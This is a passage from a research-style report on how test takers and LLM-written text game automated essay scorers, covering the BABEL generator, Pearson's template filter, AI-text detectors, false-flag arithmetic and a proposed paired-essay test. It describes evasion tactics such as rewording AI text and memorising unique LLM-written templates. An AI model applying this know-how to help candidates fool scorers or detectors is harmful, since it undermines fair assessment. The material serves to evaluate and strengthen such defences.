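| Empty essays from a different LLM | Low | The scorer learned one LLM's habits |
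| Well-argued essays from both LLMs | High | The scorer penalises anything that reads like LLM prose |
| Student essays | Varies | Augmentation made the scorer less accurate for honest writers |

Blinded human raters should score all four groups, because an LLM told to write an empty essay may still include a good argument. The training data should also contain well-argued LLM essays with high scores. Otherwise, the scorer could most easily fit its labels by marking down all LLM prose. It would then appear to succeed on both groups of empty essays, but it would harm honest students who write in a similar style, and a gamer could evade it by rewriting the LLM's text in their own words.

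## Testing filters that flag unusual responses

An anomaly filter flags unusual responses but, unlike retraining, doesn't change how the scorer scores them. A gamer who knows what the filter checks for will therefore try to write something that looks ordinary. The published tests vary greatly in how much the gamer adapted, from a nonsense generator that never changed to test takers who learned new material after each update.

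### BABEL's nonsense

Perelman and three students built the BABEL generator in 2014 to answer a common argument for automated scoring, that expert writers could fool the programs but students could not. Perelman reasoned in *BABEL Generator* that if a computer with no understanding could get high scores, students could learn to do the same. BABEL fills recurring sentence frames with long, rare words loosely related to the user's keywords. For example, an essay about snow and another about careers both contain a sentence that starts "The reply to this query is that", and in the snow essay, that sentence ends "snowfall is pugnaciously Libertarian."

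BABEL's essays were about 500 words long, because some scorers accepted no more. E-rater accepted up to 1,000 words, so for longer essays Perelman generated two from the same keywords and mixed their paragraphs at random. He submitted the essays to a paid GRE practice site that used e-rater. The 38 scores that he lists break down by length as follows:

| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
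|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 700 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 700 to 949 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 950 to 999 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

No essay got less than a 4 out of 6, and doubling the amount of nonsense usually raised the score. One further essay, of 1,071 words, got a zero and a notice that it was too long to score accurately, which made that filter easy to avoid.

ETS responded by developing a detector, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). The study used more than 100,000 BABEL essays generated for 100 questions from three high-stakes tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and none triggered its existing flags. A 2016 version with a new measure of coherence gave many of them a 3 on three of the five tasks. Scores did not change on a task that asked for a summary of two sources.

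The detector is a random forest, a program that takes a majority vote among many decision trees. It uses the features e-rater already computes. The researchers trained it on BABEL essays and on honest essays with similar e-rater scores, so it could not succeed just by flagging high scores. On essays held back from training, it caught all 21,851 BABEL essays and flagged none of the 19,409 honest ones.

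This was a matched test, and it was easier than the perfect result suggests. Cahill and colleagues compared the two groups on each feature using a statistic that is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The feature for rare vocabulary reached 1.00 on all five tasks, so a cut-off on vocabulary alone would have separated the groups almost perfectly. E-rater's coherence measure reached only 0.22 to 0.59 on four of the tasks. The detector could therefore recognise BABEL essays by their vocabulary, without measuring whether the sentences meant anything.

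The evidence on false flags is stronger, and few essay filters have had such a large test on real candidates. The researchers ran the detector on 434,656 real exam essays, and according to their table it flagged 90, or 0.02%. (The abstract's figure of 76 covers only the summary task.) Human raters had given 58 of the 90 a zero or no score, 31 a score of 1, and one a score of 2, so the filter would have harmed almost nobody.

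Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general measure but did not build it into the detector. It averages the similarity between the vectors of every pair of content words in an essay, where words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. On an opinion task, BABEL essays averaged 0.093 and honest essays 0.132, with almost no overlap. On the summary task, honest essays averaged 0.103 and the two groups overlapped considerably. A cut-off low enough to avoid flagging honest summaries would miss many BABEL essays.

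They note that "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" makes no more sense when reworded as "Why is holiday so rowdy to greed?", so a version of BABEL with an everyday word list might get past the vocabulary check and escape the detector. That version would probably also lose some of the points that e-rater gives for rare words, which is an advantage of building a filter from the scorer's own features. The cohesion measure might still catch the plainer nonsense, but it would not catch on-topic filler such as the circular text about phones, because the words in such text are all closely related.

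### Whether the BABEL detector solves a real problem

Perelman replied in 2020 that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because no student could run BABEL in an exam. He had built BABEL to show that e-rater ignores meaning, and the newer e-rater still gave its nonsense essays moderate to high scores, even though the detector flagged them. He predicted that the detector would miss students who used BABEL's methods by hand, padding their essays and memorising long, rare words.

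Cahill and colleagues had already conceded that a student was unlikely to produce such text in an exam, and that a little nonsense mixed into reasonable prose would be harder to identify. They describe defense as iterative but also call for better measures of meaning, which is closer to what Perelman wanted.

Perelman is right that the detector's perfect result doesn't show how well it would catch coached candidates. But his prediction is also untested, and an earlier ETS study by Bejar and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that rare words alone are enough to raise a score. They replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater's score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays. Perelman answers that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

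A tester could settle this by replacing 10%, 25% and 50% of the sentences in honest essays with BABEL sentences, then recording e-rater's score, the detector's decision and blind human ratings for each mixture. Candidates could exploit any mixture that kept a high machine score and avoided the flag but was marked down by human raters.

### Memorised templates

Templates are a realistic threat because test takers already use them. In *Test-takers have a say* (2023), an interview study about language tests, test takers described memorising templates for the essay sections. One participant, an English tutor, regularly sat the tests to check which strategies worked, which is much like the two-stage attack described earlier.

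*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reprints a template from the internet that starts "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world". The template is about 220 words long and has four gaps for the topic. The Pearson Test of English essay task asks for 200 to 300 words, so a candidate who fills the gaps has a nearly complete essay with advanced vocabulary and hardly any content.

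Pearson, which runs the test, developed a filter using 319 responses that experts had labelled None, Low or High according to how much template text each contained. The filter compares a response with pieces of known templates and with the question. It allows for small differences in wording and counts the words that match neither. If a 250-word response has 190 words from templates and 20 from the question, only 40 words, or 16%, count as the candidate's own. A random forest uses such counts to predict whether experts would label the response High.

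Samant and colleagues avoided training a model directly on the words of the responses, because the model would have learned the particular templates in the training data. Their design lets the developer add a new template to the list without retraining.

On 106 test responses, the filter caught 32 of the 55 labelled High and flagged none of the other 51. Pearson had chosen a strict threshold to protect honest candidates, which is one reason the filter missed 42% of the heavily templated responses. But 51 responses are too few to establish a low false flag rate. With a true rate of nearly 6%, a sample of 51 would still contain no false flags about one time in twenty.

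*Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024), Pearson's account of its defenses, describes a larger check. Two raters independently judged 2,000 essays and agreed on 1,530. Among those, the filter flagged 16 that neither rater considered gamed. Pearson examined the 16, found large amounts of known template text in each, and concluded that the filter was right about all of them.

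Pearson may well be correct. Samant and colleagues report that raters tend to give the first essay built on a template the benefit of the doubt and notice the pattern only after several near-identical essays. But the reviewers rechecked only essays that the filter had flagged, so they were not blind. The reported rate of 1.04% is also too low for a false flag rate, because it is 16 essays as a share of all 1,530 rather than of the honest ones alone. If half of the 1,530 were honest, the rate before the recheck would be 2.1%.

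Even trained raters disagree about which responses count as templated. In a separate exercise with 4,000 responses and a yes-or-no label, pairs of raters agreed 77% of the time, with a kappa (the unweighted version of QWK) of 0.446. Many candidates start with a template and add their own writing, so there is no clear boundary for people or filters to use.

### How test takers responded to the template filter

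In 2022 Pearson began giving an automatic zero to responses above the filter's threshold. The detection rate then fell steadily. Samant and colleagues doubted that candidates had given up templates. They checked recent responses and social media and found that many had switched to new ones. Influencers were telling their followers that "the algorithm had changed." Pearson added the new templates and released an updated filter. The detection rate jumped and then fell again, as it did after later releases.

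This is the closest published equivalent to an adaptive test of an essay filter, and candidates and coaches carried it out. They needed only scores and shared experience, not access to the filter's code. Samant and colleagues withheld the actual rates and dates, so nobody outside Pearson can tell whether each update worked for weeks or months, or how much of its effect was lost.

The detection rate can also fall because candidates are writing better responses. Samant and colleagues report that online advice increasingly tells candidates to answer the question, put more than single words into the gaps and check their grammar, and a candidate who follows this advice may end up writing a real essay. To tell whether candidates are improving or evading the filter, Pearson could have raters label a random sample of unflagged responses each month. If the filter were missing more templates, raters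 would find more of them in the sample.

LLMs threaten this kind of filter more than new templates from influencers do. Pearson finds new templates by searching the web and by comparing large numbers of responses for similar passages. Both methods depend on many people using the same text. A candidate who memorises a personal template written by an LLM may be the only person who ever submits it, so the filter would count almost every word as the candidate's own. A literature search found no test of a template filter against unique templates, though one may exist. Such a test would be simple to run. An LLM would write several hundred templates, volunteers or software would fill the gaps for real questions, and the tester would compare how often the filter catches these templates with how often it catches those already on its list.

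Hughes and Clesham describe a second layer of defense that combines the filter with human judgement. Raters see whether the filter found significant, some, or little to no evidence of gaming, and then score the response for content. If the rater and the automated system disagree, a senior rater decides. Pearson introduced this layer in 2024 for two speaking tasks, not for the essay. Its validation study compared speaking scores for 998 people with and without the human layer and found a correlation of 0.95, so human scoring changed little for most people. But the raters in that study could not see the filter's evidence, so the study does not show whether the filter's labels help raters find templates or merely lead them to agree.

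### Detectors of machine-written text

When a candidate's text is unique, a developer can try to detect whether a machine wrote it. Many detectors use perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ words,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each word after reading the previous ones. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. LLMs tend to choose probable words, so their prose usually has lower perplexity than human prose. Other detectors look for differences in style, or fine-tune a language model on examples of both kinds of text.

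Early detectors of AI-generated exam essays were very accurate. *Detection of AI-generated Essays in Writing Assessments* (Yan, Fauss and colleagues, 2023) used 4,000 human essays and 4,000 by GPT-3, an early LLM whose essays e-rater tended to score highly. The researchers added typing errors to the GPT-3 essays to imitate a candidate copying from a screen. A fine-tuned detector correctly classified 99.75% of the test essays, and one that used e-rater's features correctly classified 96%. But apart from the added errors, the GPT-3 essays were unedited, and the researchers warned that enough revision might remove the difference between AI and human essays.

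In early 2024, Peng, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Hidding the Ghostwriters* that existing detectors caught most unaltered AI-written student essays but often did little better than guessing after light rewording. Retraining the detectors on reworded essays helped only modestly.

Essays from new LLMs can also evade a detector without any rewording. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, trained a separate detector on GRE essays from each of seven OpenAI models, then tested each detector on essays from all seven, including the six held out of its training. Detectors trained on essays from GPT-4 or its close relatives worked well across that group but generally struggled with essays from GPT-5 and o4-mini. A detector trained on essays from all seven models did very well on each. Developers therefore have to keep adding essays from new models to the training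 data, much as Pearson has to keep adding templates.

Detection has since improved sharply. In March 2026, Hao still called it highly unreliable to ask an LLM whether a machine wrote an essay. By December, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, had tested this method on about 36,000 documents from 24 collections, including student essays. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, also caught 97% and flagged no human texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the comparison showed that Pangram cost much more than GPT-6.1 Sol, an LLM that performed about as well. Pangram cost $376 per 1,000 documents and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27.

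Deliberate evasion remains a problem. In August 2026, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues reported in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* that two commercial detectors flagged fewer than 4% of AI-rewritten research abstracts after a commercial tool reworded them. The study used an older version of Pangram, and it used abstracts rather than student essays. An adaptive test of the newest detectors would need to include such rewording and have human raters check that the reworded essays still deserved the same score.

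An honest writer's risk of being flagged depends heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. The false flag rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Such detectors respond partly to style, whoever produced it. Professional editing by a human raised one detector's false flag rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%.

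### Authorship and content are different questions

A perfect detector of machine-written text would still not be a detector of gaming, because it judges who wrote a text and not whether the text deserves its score. The two come apart in both directions:

| Essay | Correct verdict on authorship | Deserves a high score? |
|---|---|---|
| A student argues well in their own words | Human | Yes |
| A candidate recalls a coach's empty template | Human | No |
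| An LLM writes a well-argued essay | Machine | Yes, as a text |
| An LLM writes fluent filler | Machine | No |

A testing program may rightly reject the LLM's good essay because the candidate did not write it, but enforcing this rule against cheating does not make the scorer better at judging content. The coach's template is harder for the detector to catch, because a human wrote it and the detector passes the essay when it correctly labels it "human."

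Candidates can also memorise filler written by an LLM. If they reproduce it exactly, a detector may still recognise the prose. In practice they will forget phrases, fill gaps and add sentences, which creates the mixture of human and machine writing that Hao says no generally applicable method can reliably identify. They can also memorise only the LLM's points and write them up in their own words. Desai and colleagues gave LLMs stories that people had written from a machine's ideas, and asked them to judge where the ideas came from separately from who wrote the prose. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas 98% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon only 30%, and even a correct identification would not show whether the ideas were any good.

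Tests with a small, fixed set of questions are a partial exception. Hao describes a method that generates about 200 LLM essays per question and looks for passages that overlap with a candidate's response. It could catch memorised LLM text that the candidate had partly edited, if the generated essays contained similar passages. Hao also recommends recording keystrokes, because people who copy a finished text pause and revise less than people who are composing one. People typing from memory may show a similar pattern, whether the memorised text came from an LLM or a coach. In an exam, recording keystrokes could therefore guard against content-poor text better than any analysis of the prose.

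### What a false flag rate means when gaming is rare

A filter with a low false flag rate can still be wrong about most of the essays it flags. Suppose 100,000 candidates each write an essay and 1% of them game the scorer, giving 1,000 gamed essays and 99,000 honest ones. A filter that catches 90% of the gamed essays and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones produces 900 correct flags and 990 false ones, so more than half of the flagged candidates are honest.

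Now suppose writers learn how the filter works and its catch rate falls to 20%. It correctly flags 200 gamed essays and still wrongly flags 990 honest ones, because honest candidates have not changed their writing. Five in six flagged candidates are now honest, and 800 gamed essays get through.

If $p$ is the share of gamed essays, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false flag rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}$$

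The last two rows below use the 0.01% false flag rate that Desai and colleagues found for Gemini 4 Carbon. The first of these rows pairs it with that model's 97% catch rate, and the last row pairs it with 4%, roughly the catch rate after rewording in Karr and colleagues' study. The last row is an illustration, since its two rates come from different detectors.

| Catch rate | False flag rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct | Gamed essays missed |
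|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% | 100 |
| 20% | 1% | 200 | 990 | 17% | 800 |
| 97% | 0.01% | 970 | 10 | 99% | 30 |
| 4% | 0.01% | 40 | 10 | 80% | 960 |

Adaptation makes the flags unreliable when the false flag rate is 1%. When the rate is 0.01%, most flags are still correct, so the filter appears to work even though it misses nearly all the gamed essays.

At the other extreme, one of the detectors that Park and colleagues tested, Fast-DetectGPT, flagged 25.2% of the unedited human manuscripts. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 25,000 of the 99,000 honest candidates.

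The share of flags that are correct depends on how common gaming is. If 10% of 100,000 candidates gamed the scorer, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 9,000 correct flags and 900 false ones, so 91% of its flags would be correct. More than 1% of candidates may use templates on some tests, but Pearson has not published its rates of template use.

A testing program that tracks only the number of flags will underestimate the effect of adaptation. In the first example, the total falls by 37%, from 1,890 to 1,190, while the number of gamed essays caught falls by 78%. The total falls less because most of the flags are false.

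### Sending flagged essays to people

The usual remedy is human review. In high-stakes tests, ETS typically sends flagged essays to a human rater, and Cahill and colleagues suggest reporting a zero only where no human is available, as on a practice site. With human review, the program pays a little more when an essay is wrongly flagged, but the candidate still gets a score. Pearson automatically gives flagged essays a zero, so a false flag could lose a candidate a university place or a visa. This explains why Pearson set such a strict threshold and accepted so many misses.

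As writers adapt, reviewers spend more time for each gamed essay they find. Assuming each review takes five minutes, the 1,890 flags in the first example need about 158 hours, or 10.5 minutes per gamed essay found. After adaptation, the 1,190 flags need only about 99 hours in total, but 30 minutes per gamed essay found. The program may then be tempted to drop the filter just when gaming is succeeding.

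What the program asks the reviewer to decide also matters. People are poor at deciding whether a machine wrote a text. Yan and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 and 2021 in which people were rarely right more than 60% to 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People also agree with each other only about 80% of the time on whether a response is templated. But trained raters know how to score an essay against a rubric. If the reviewer scores the flagged essay without being told why it was flagged, and that score replaces the machine's, nobody has to prove how the essay was written. An honest candidate gets a fair score, and an empty template gets a low one if the rater notices that it is empty.

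A rater scoring blind can find a template convincing if they have never seen it. The program could ask for a blind score first, then show the rater the matching template and let them revise the score with a written reason. Comparing the two scores would show how much the filter's evidence changes human judgement, which Pearson's validation study did not measure.

Human review of flagged essays doesn't catch the gamed essays that the filter misses. To estimate how many there are, a program also has to review a random sample of unflagged essays. In the example after adaptation, 800 of the 98,810 unflagged essays are gamed, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about eight, though chance could easily make it four or twelve. At five minutes per essay, reviewing that sample would take about 83 hours. A program can reduce this work by sampling more heavily from essays with high machine scores, where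 successful gaming should be concentrated, as long as it still includes some from every score level.

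## Testing fluent, on-topic text with little content

Questions of authorship aside, an essay that offers almost no reasons and still gets a high score is a scoring error.

Testing for this error requires a workable definition of content-poor text. The GRE's scoring guide, reprinted in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024), supplies most of one. A typical 5 has "logically sound reasons and/or well-chosen examples", while a 2 may have "few, if any, relevant reasons or examples". But an essay can also get a 2 for bad grammar, so a low overall score isn't enough to show that it lacks content. Whatever instructions produced it, a text should count as content-poor only if trained raters who don't know its origin give it a low mark for reasons and evidence and a good mark for language. On six-point scales, the limits could be 2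 or below for reasons and evidence and 4 or above for language.

Text like this meets the criteria that most defenses check. Its sentences connect, it stays on topic, it contains few errors, and it doesn't resemble the simulated nonsense used in retraining or any known template. A detector of machine-written text may flag it, but would also flag a good essay written by the same LLM.

### E-rater and expert raters on the same LLM essays

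The most direct evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues, most of whom work at ETS. They had each of ten LLMs write 100 essays of about 500 words for each of two GRE questions. Expert GRE raters, who did not know that any of the essays came from an LLM, scored all 2,000 from 0 to 6. E-rater also scored them.

| LLM | Raters' mean | E-rater's mean | Score inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
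| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

For the four LLMs not shown, inflation was between 0.66 and 0.69. E-rater also missed differences that the raters saw. It gave a 5 or 6 to 94.5% of the Llama 3 8B essays, while the raters gave those scores to 17%.

The 2023 Llama essays are the extreme case. The raters gave 78% of them a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or higher. Zhong and colleagues say the general pattern occurs because LLM essays combine almost perfect language with "shallow meanings", which e-rater's features do not measure.

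Their data on those features support this. E-rater's "development" feature, which reflects the average length of an essay's parts, was higher for the 2023 Llama essays than for any other group, including a sample of essays by real candidates. A typical part was about 84 words long in the Llama essays, 73 in the candidates' essays and 44 in GPT-4o's. Yet the raters liked the Llama essays least, and those essays probably lacked development.

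This test still does not isolate content. The raters gave one overall score, so it is unclear how much of Llama's 1.82 was due to missing reasons and how much to rambling or misreading the question. The study also reports no scores for the candidates' essays, so there is no baseline. If e-rater overrates any 500-word answer to these two questions by 0.3 points, that would explain Gemini's inflation but leave most of Llama's unexplained.

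### Neural scorers trained on student essays

Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023), in *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, compared several kinds of scorer using 15,437 human essays from ASAP and a Cambridge exam for learners of English, and 3,023 essays that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for the same questions. They trained seven scorers on the human essays alone and adjusted for length when comparing scores. The examples in the table are average scores for human and GPT-3.5 essays, on a scale from 0 to 1.

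| Scorers | Which essays scored higher | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based (SVR, XGBoost) | Human, by 10–15% | XGBoost: 0.72 against 0.65 |
| Older neural networks (CNN, GRU) | Human, by 26–32% | none given |
| Transformers (BERT, RoBERTa) | GPT, by about 10–15% | BERT: 0.68 against 0.78 |

BERT and RoBERTa, which are transformers (the family of neural networks that includes modern language models), matched human scores on the human-written essays most closely. Their bias toward GPT essays was weaker for essays from GPT-4 than for those from GPT-3.5.

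Bevilacqua and colleagues offer three explanations. The older scorers rely on fixed vocabularies, while transformers can split an unfamiliar word into pieces and still use it. BERT and RoBERTa were also trained partly on the same kinds of text as the GPT models, such as Wikipedia and books, so GPT prose may resemble their training text. Or the transformers may simply be better scorers that are more accurate on new kinds of text.

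Only the familiarity explanation implies that BERT was wrong, and the evidence for it is mixed. Bevilacqua and colleagues measured attention, which indicates how much BERT uses each word. BERT gave attention to some words that occurred only in GPT essays, such as "intricacy" and the surname Brontë, which could have appeared in its earlier training data. But for the words that best distinguish GPT essays from human ones, attention was nearly always higher when the word appeared in a human essay.

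No human raters scored the GPT essays, partly because the researchers worried that people's attitudes to automation would affect the ratings. The 10 to 15% is therefore a difference between groups of essays, not score inflation. Students in grades 7 to 10 wrote the ASAP essays, and GPT-3.5 may well have written better ones. The study does show that scorers trained on the same human essays can differ in whether they score GPT essays higher or lower than student essays.

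Both of these studies used LLMs from 2024 or earlier. Later work has mostly asked how LLMs score LLM prose.

### LLMs scoring LLM prose

In a follow-up by the same group, *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (Oketch, Lalor and colleagues, 2025), five LLMs scored essays written by humans and by the same five LLMs. In 24 of the 25 pairings of LLM writer and grader, the LLM essays averaged higher than the human ones. For example, GPT-4 gave human essays an average of 0.54 and GPT-4o's essays 0.79.

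Graders favouring their own prose can't explain most of this. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gave their own essays the highest average, but GPT-4 ranked its own third of five, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked its own last. Graders may also prefer predictable text. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 gives higher scores to text with low perplexity, which LLM prose usually has.

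The Estonian school-exam study, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, produced a more extreme result. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays using the scoring rubric rewritten as advice, then graded them in separate sessions. Nineteen got the maximum of 27 points and one got 26. GPT-4.1 gave students an average of 18.2, while human graders gave the same students 13.95. Because nearly every LLM essay got full marks, the scores can't distinguish thoughtful essays from any empty ones.

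Again, nobody had people score the LLM essays in either study, so some or all of these high scores may be deserved.

Other studies suggest that LLMs mark generously for qualities that fluent filler has. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) compared five LLMs with human graders on 67 Italian university essays and found that the LLMs tended to inflate marks for coherence. *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) found that essay scorers and LLMs generally ignored harmful claims, such as racist ones, when scoring well-formed LLM essays. When asked directly whether essays were harmful, GPT-4 Turbo identified only 46% of the harmful ones. This suggests that a scorer can give little weight to what an essay claims, though a harmful essay may contain plenty of reasons, and the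 usual rubrics don't mention ethics.

### Changing the content and keeping the style

None of these studies varied content while holding fluency fixed. Adding filler to real essays doesn't achieve this either. Ravindran and Choi added an empty paragraph, and Walsh and Ivan added a stock sentence, but both left all the original reasons in place.

Researchers have more often run the opposite experiment, changing the style and keeping the content. *Beyond Agreement* (2024) had LLMs correct, simplify or complicate student essays. *Style over Substance?* (2026) did something similar with research papers and LLM reviewers. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 20 essay questions and made versions with informal language, grammar errors or non-native phrasing. They told two LLM graders to ignore style, but Llama 3.3 still deducted an average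 of 1.90 points out of 10 for informal language, and Qwen 2.5 deducted 1.20. The penalties on mathematics and programming answers were close to zero.

If a grader takes off points for rough style despite instructions not to, a gamer can probably gain points by polishing. However, human scorers rated only the standard answers, not the rewritten ones, so some of the informal versions may have been less clear. The experiment also can't show how a grader would score polished text with the reasons removed.

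The closest experiment of that kind used research ideas rather than essays. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and had an LLM write 15 versions of each. A "hollow" version keeps the persuasive presentation but removes the substantive support. Other versions add a logical flaw, enrich the idea or change only the style. LLM judges gave the version with more substance a higher score in only 50.4% of pairs. When the stronger idea was written in plain language and the weaker one in impressive language, the figure was 55.4%.

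Those rates look worse than they are because Ji and colleagues count a tie as a failure. A judge that often gives both versions a 7 could fail 50% of the time without ever scoring the weaker idea higher. But a tie still helps the gamer, who gets the same score for less work.

The researchers also trained a small model to identify the style of each text and warn the judge not to reward it. With these warnings, the two rates rose to 75.9% and 89.9%. This would be a promising defense for essay scorers, but the warnings concern the kinds of style in the researchers' collection, such as overconfidence and grand claims. A gamer who knew about them could ask an LLM for modest, plain filler.

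Huang and colleagues' study of LLM activations already includes suitable pairs of essays, each a good answer and a spoiled version of it. They started with 26 highly rated answers from a Taiwanese English exam and told an LLM to spoil one criterion while keeping the other criteria and the overall meaning the same and the length within 10%. Two trained raters checked every spoiled version. In the longest task, one criterion was the relevance of the argument. In the small LLMs they studied, the direction separating good arguments from spoiled ones was almost unrelated to the direction for grammar, with a similarity of −0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. So the scorer may contain information that an argument is bad even when the score doesn't use it separately, as their steering experiment suggested. But they were studying the scorer's internals, and spoiling an argument's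 relevance is different from removing its reasons.

### A paired-essay test

A literature search found no study that gave matched essays with and without developed reasons to both a defended and an undefended essay scorer, though one may exist. Such a test could build on the methods above.

For each question, an LLM writes an essay with several developed reasons and some evidence. It then writes a second version in which each reason or example becomes a restatement or a generality, with the same number of paragraphs and sentences and nearly the same number of words. Here are invented sentences from such a pair:

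> A phone that buzzes during a maths lesson distracts its owner and the students nearby, so a ban protects people who never chose to bring one.

> A phone that appears during a school lesson affects its owner and the students nearby, so a ban raises questions that people need to consider carefully.

Both sentences have 26 words and a similar structure, but only the one about buzzing gives a reason for a ban. The tester can check how closely they match with measures like those in *Beyond Agreement*, which cover length, vocabulary variety and rarity, sentence complexity, and errors. At least two LLMs should write pairs.

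Trained raters then score the essays, mixed with student essays on the same questions. No rater sees both members of a pair. The raters give each essay an overall score and separate marks for reasons and for language. The tester keeps only the pairs whose language marks match and whose marks for reasons differ by, say, two points or more. A different panel should supply the scores for the final analysis, so that selecting pairs on noisy marks doesn't exaggerate the inflation.

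Suppose the raters give the developed essay a 5 and the empty one a 2, and the undefended scorer gives them 5 and 4. The empty essay's score inflation is 2 points. The table shows this result and three that a defended scorer might produce.

| Scores from | Developed essay | Empty essay | Inflation of the empty essay | Content gap missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 5 | 2 | | |
| Undefended scorer | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
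| Defense that works | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defense with no effect | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Defense that marks down all LLM prose | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last column compares the gaps within the pair. If $H$ is the raters' score and $S$ the scorer's,

$$\text{gap missed} = (H_{\text{developed}} - H_{\text{empty}}) - (S_{\text{developed}} - S_{\text{empty}})$$

For the undefended scorer, the gap is 3 − 1 = 2. It is also 2 for the defense that marks down all LLM prose, even though that defense gives the empty essay the right score. A tester who used only empty essays would call that defense a success. The gap also stays the same if a scorer overrates everything by a point, so it distinguishes failure to detect missing content from general leniency. Both columns are necessary because a gamer benefits from either fault.

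Some defenses flag essays instead of changing their scores. For those, the tester should report what percentage of developed essays and what percentage of empty essays the defense flags. A defense that flags 60% of each does not distinguish essays with content from essays without it.

The test requires a manageable amount of work. If the missed gap has a standard deviation of 1 point across pairs, 100 pairs would give its average with a standard error of about 0.1 points. Giving each of the 200 essays two final ratings would take about 33 hours at five minutes per rating, plus the time to select pairs and rate student essays. The pairs should cover at least 20 questions, because the two that Zhong and colleagues used are too few to show whether a result depends on the question.

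As a crude preview, their data show that the raters' average fell by 2.85 points from the GPT-4o essays to the 2023 Llama essays, while e-rater's fell by 1.28, about 45% as much. These essays were not matched for style, though, and part of the drop in e-rater's scores was probably due to differences in language.

### Raters, rubrics and essays that aren't empty

The test depends on human raters noticing that the empty essay says little, and fluent prose can impress people as well as scorers. If the raters also give it a 4, the scorer's 4 looks correct and the results don't show the error. Asking raters to list an essay's reasons before they mark it would make missing reasons easier to notice. Raters may also mark an essay down because it sounds like an LLM, but that matters less here, since both essays in a pair come from an LLM and should lose about the same amount.

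LLMs shouldn't replace the human raters in this test. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used an LLM to mark essays on seven dimensions and ratings by five admissions officers to weight each dimension. This makes sense for measuring trends in a large collection, but in a test of whether automated scorers overlook missing content, the LLM could overlook the same gaps as the scorers.

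A rubric can also reward form so heavily that an empty essay earns a good score under its own rules. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed a Korean study in which three students of Korean language and literature marked 24 LLM essays and six student essays on 16 criteria. The LLM essays averaged 71.8 out of 100 and the student essays 53.4. The criteria for correct spelling and suitable register accounted for 45% of that difference. All three markers gave every LLM essay full marks for spelling. The rubric gave half its points to expression, while the official framework it was partly based on gave 10 out of 45.

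The Estonian rubric has nine criteria worth three points each, and five of them concern vocabulary, syntax, spelling, punctuation and formatting. An essay with perfect language and no content could get 15 out of 27, more than the older students' average of 13.95, though the real exam gives content more weight. If the raters and the scorer both gave such an essay 15, score inflation would be zero, and the fault would lie with the rubric. The test therefore needs a separate human mark for the reasons an essay gives.

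That mark may be noisy. In Park and Han's data, agreement between individual readers (1 is perfect) was 0.61 for the total score but only 0.09 to 0.19 for creativity and natural phrasing. Criteria about reasons and evidence may be easier to agree on, especially for trained raters, but a tester should check this in a pilot before paying for hundreds of ratings.

The supposedly empty essays may also contain real content. Ordinary LLM essays do. In the Korean study they averaged 26.2 out of 40 for content, against 20.2 for the students, and *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) found that newer LLMs increasingly raise the content scores of learners who write with their help. So a tester can't use an LLM's normal answer as the supposedly empty essay. Even an LLM told to avoid reasons may include a sensible example. The raters' marks will reveal most of these cases, and the tester should report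 how many pairs they discarded.

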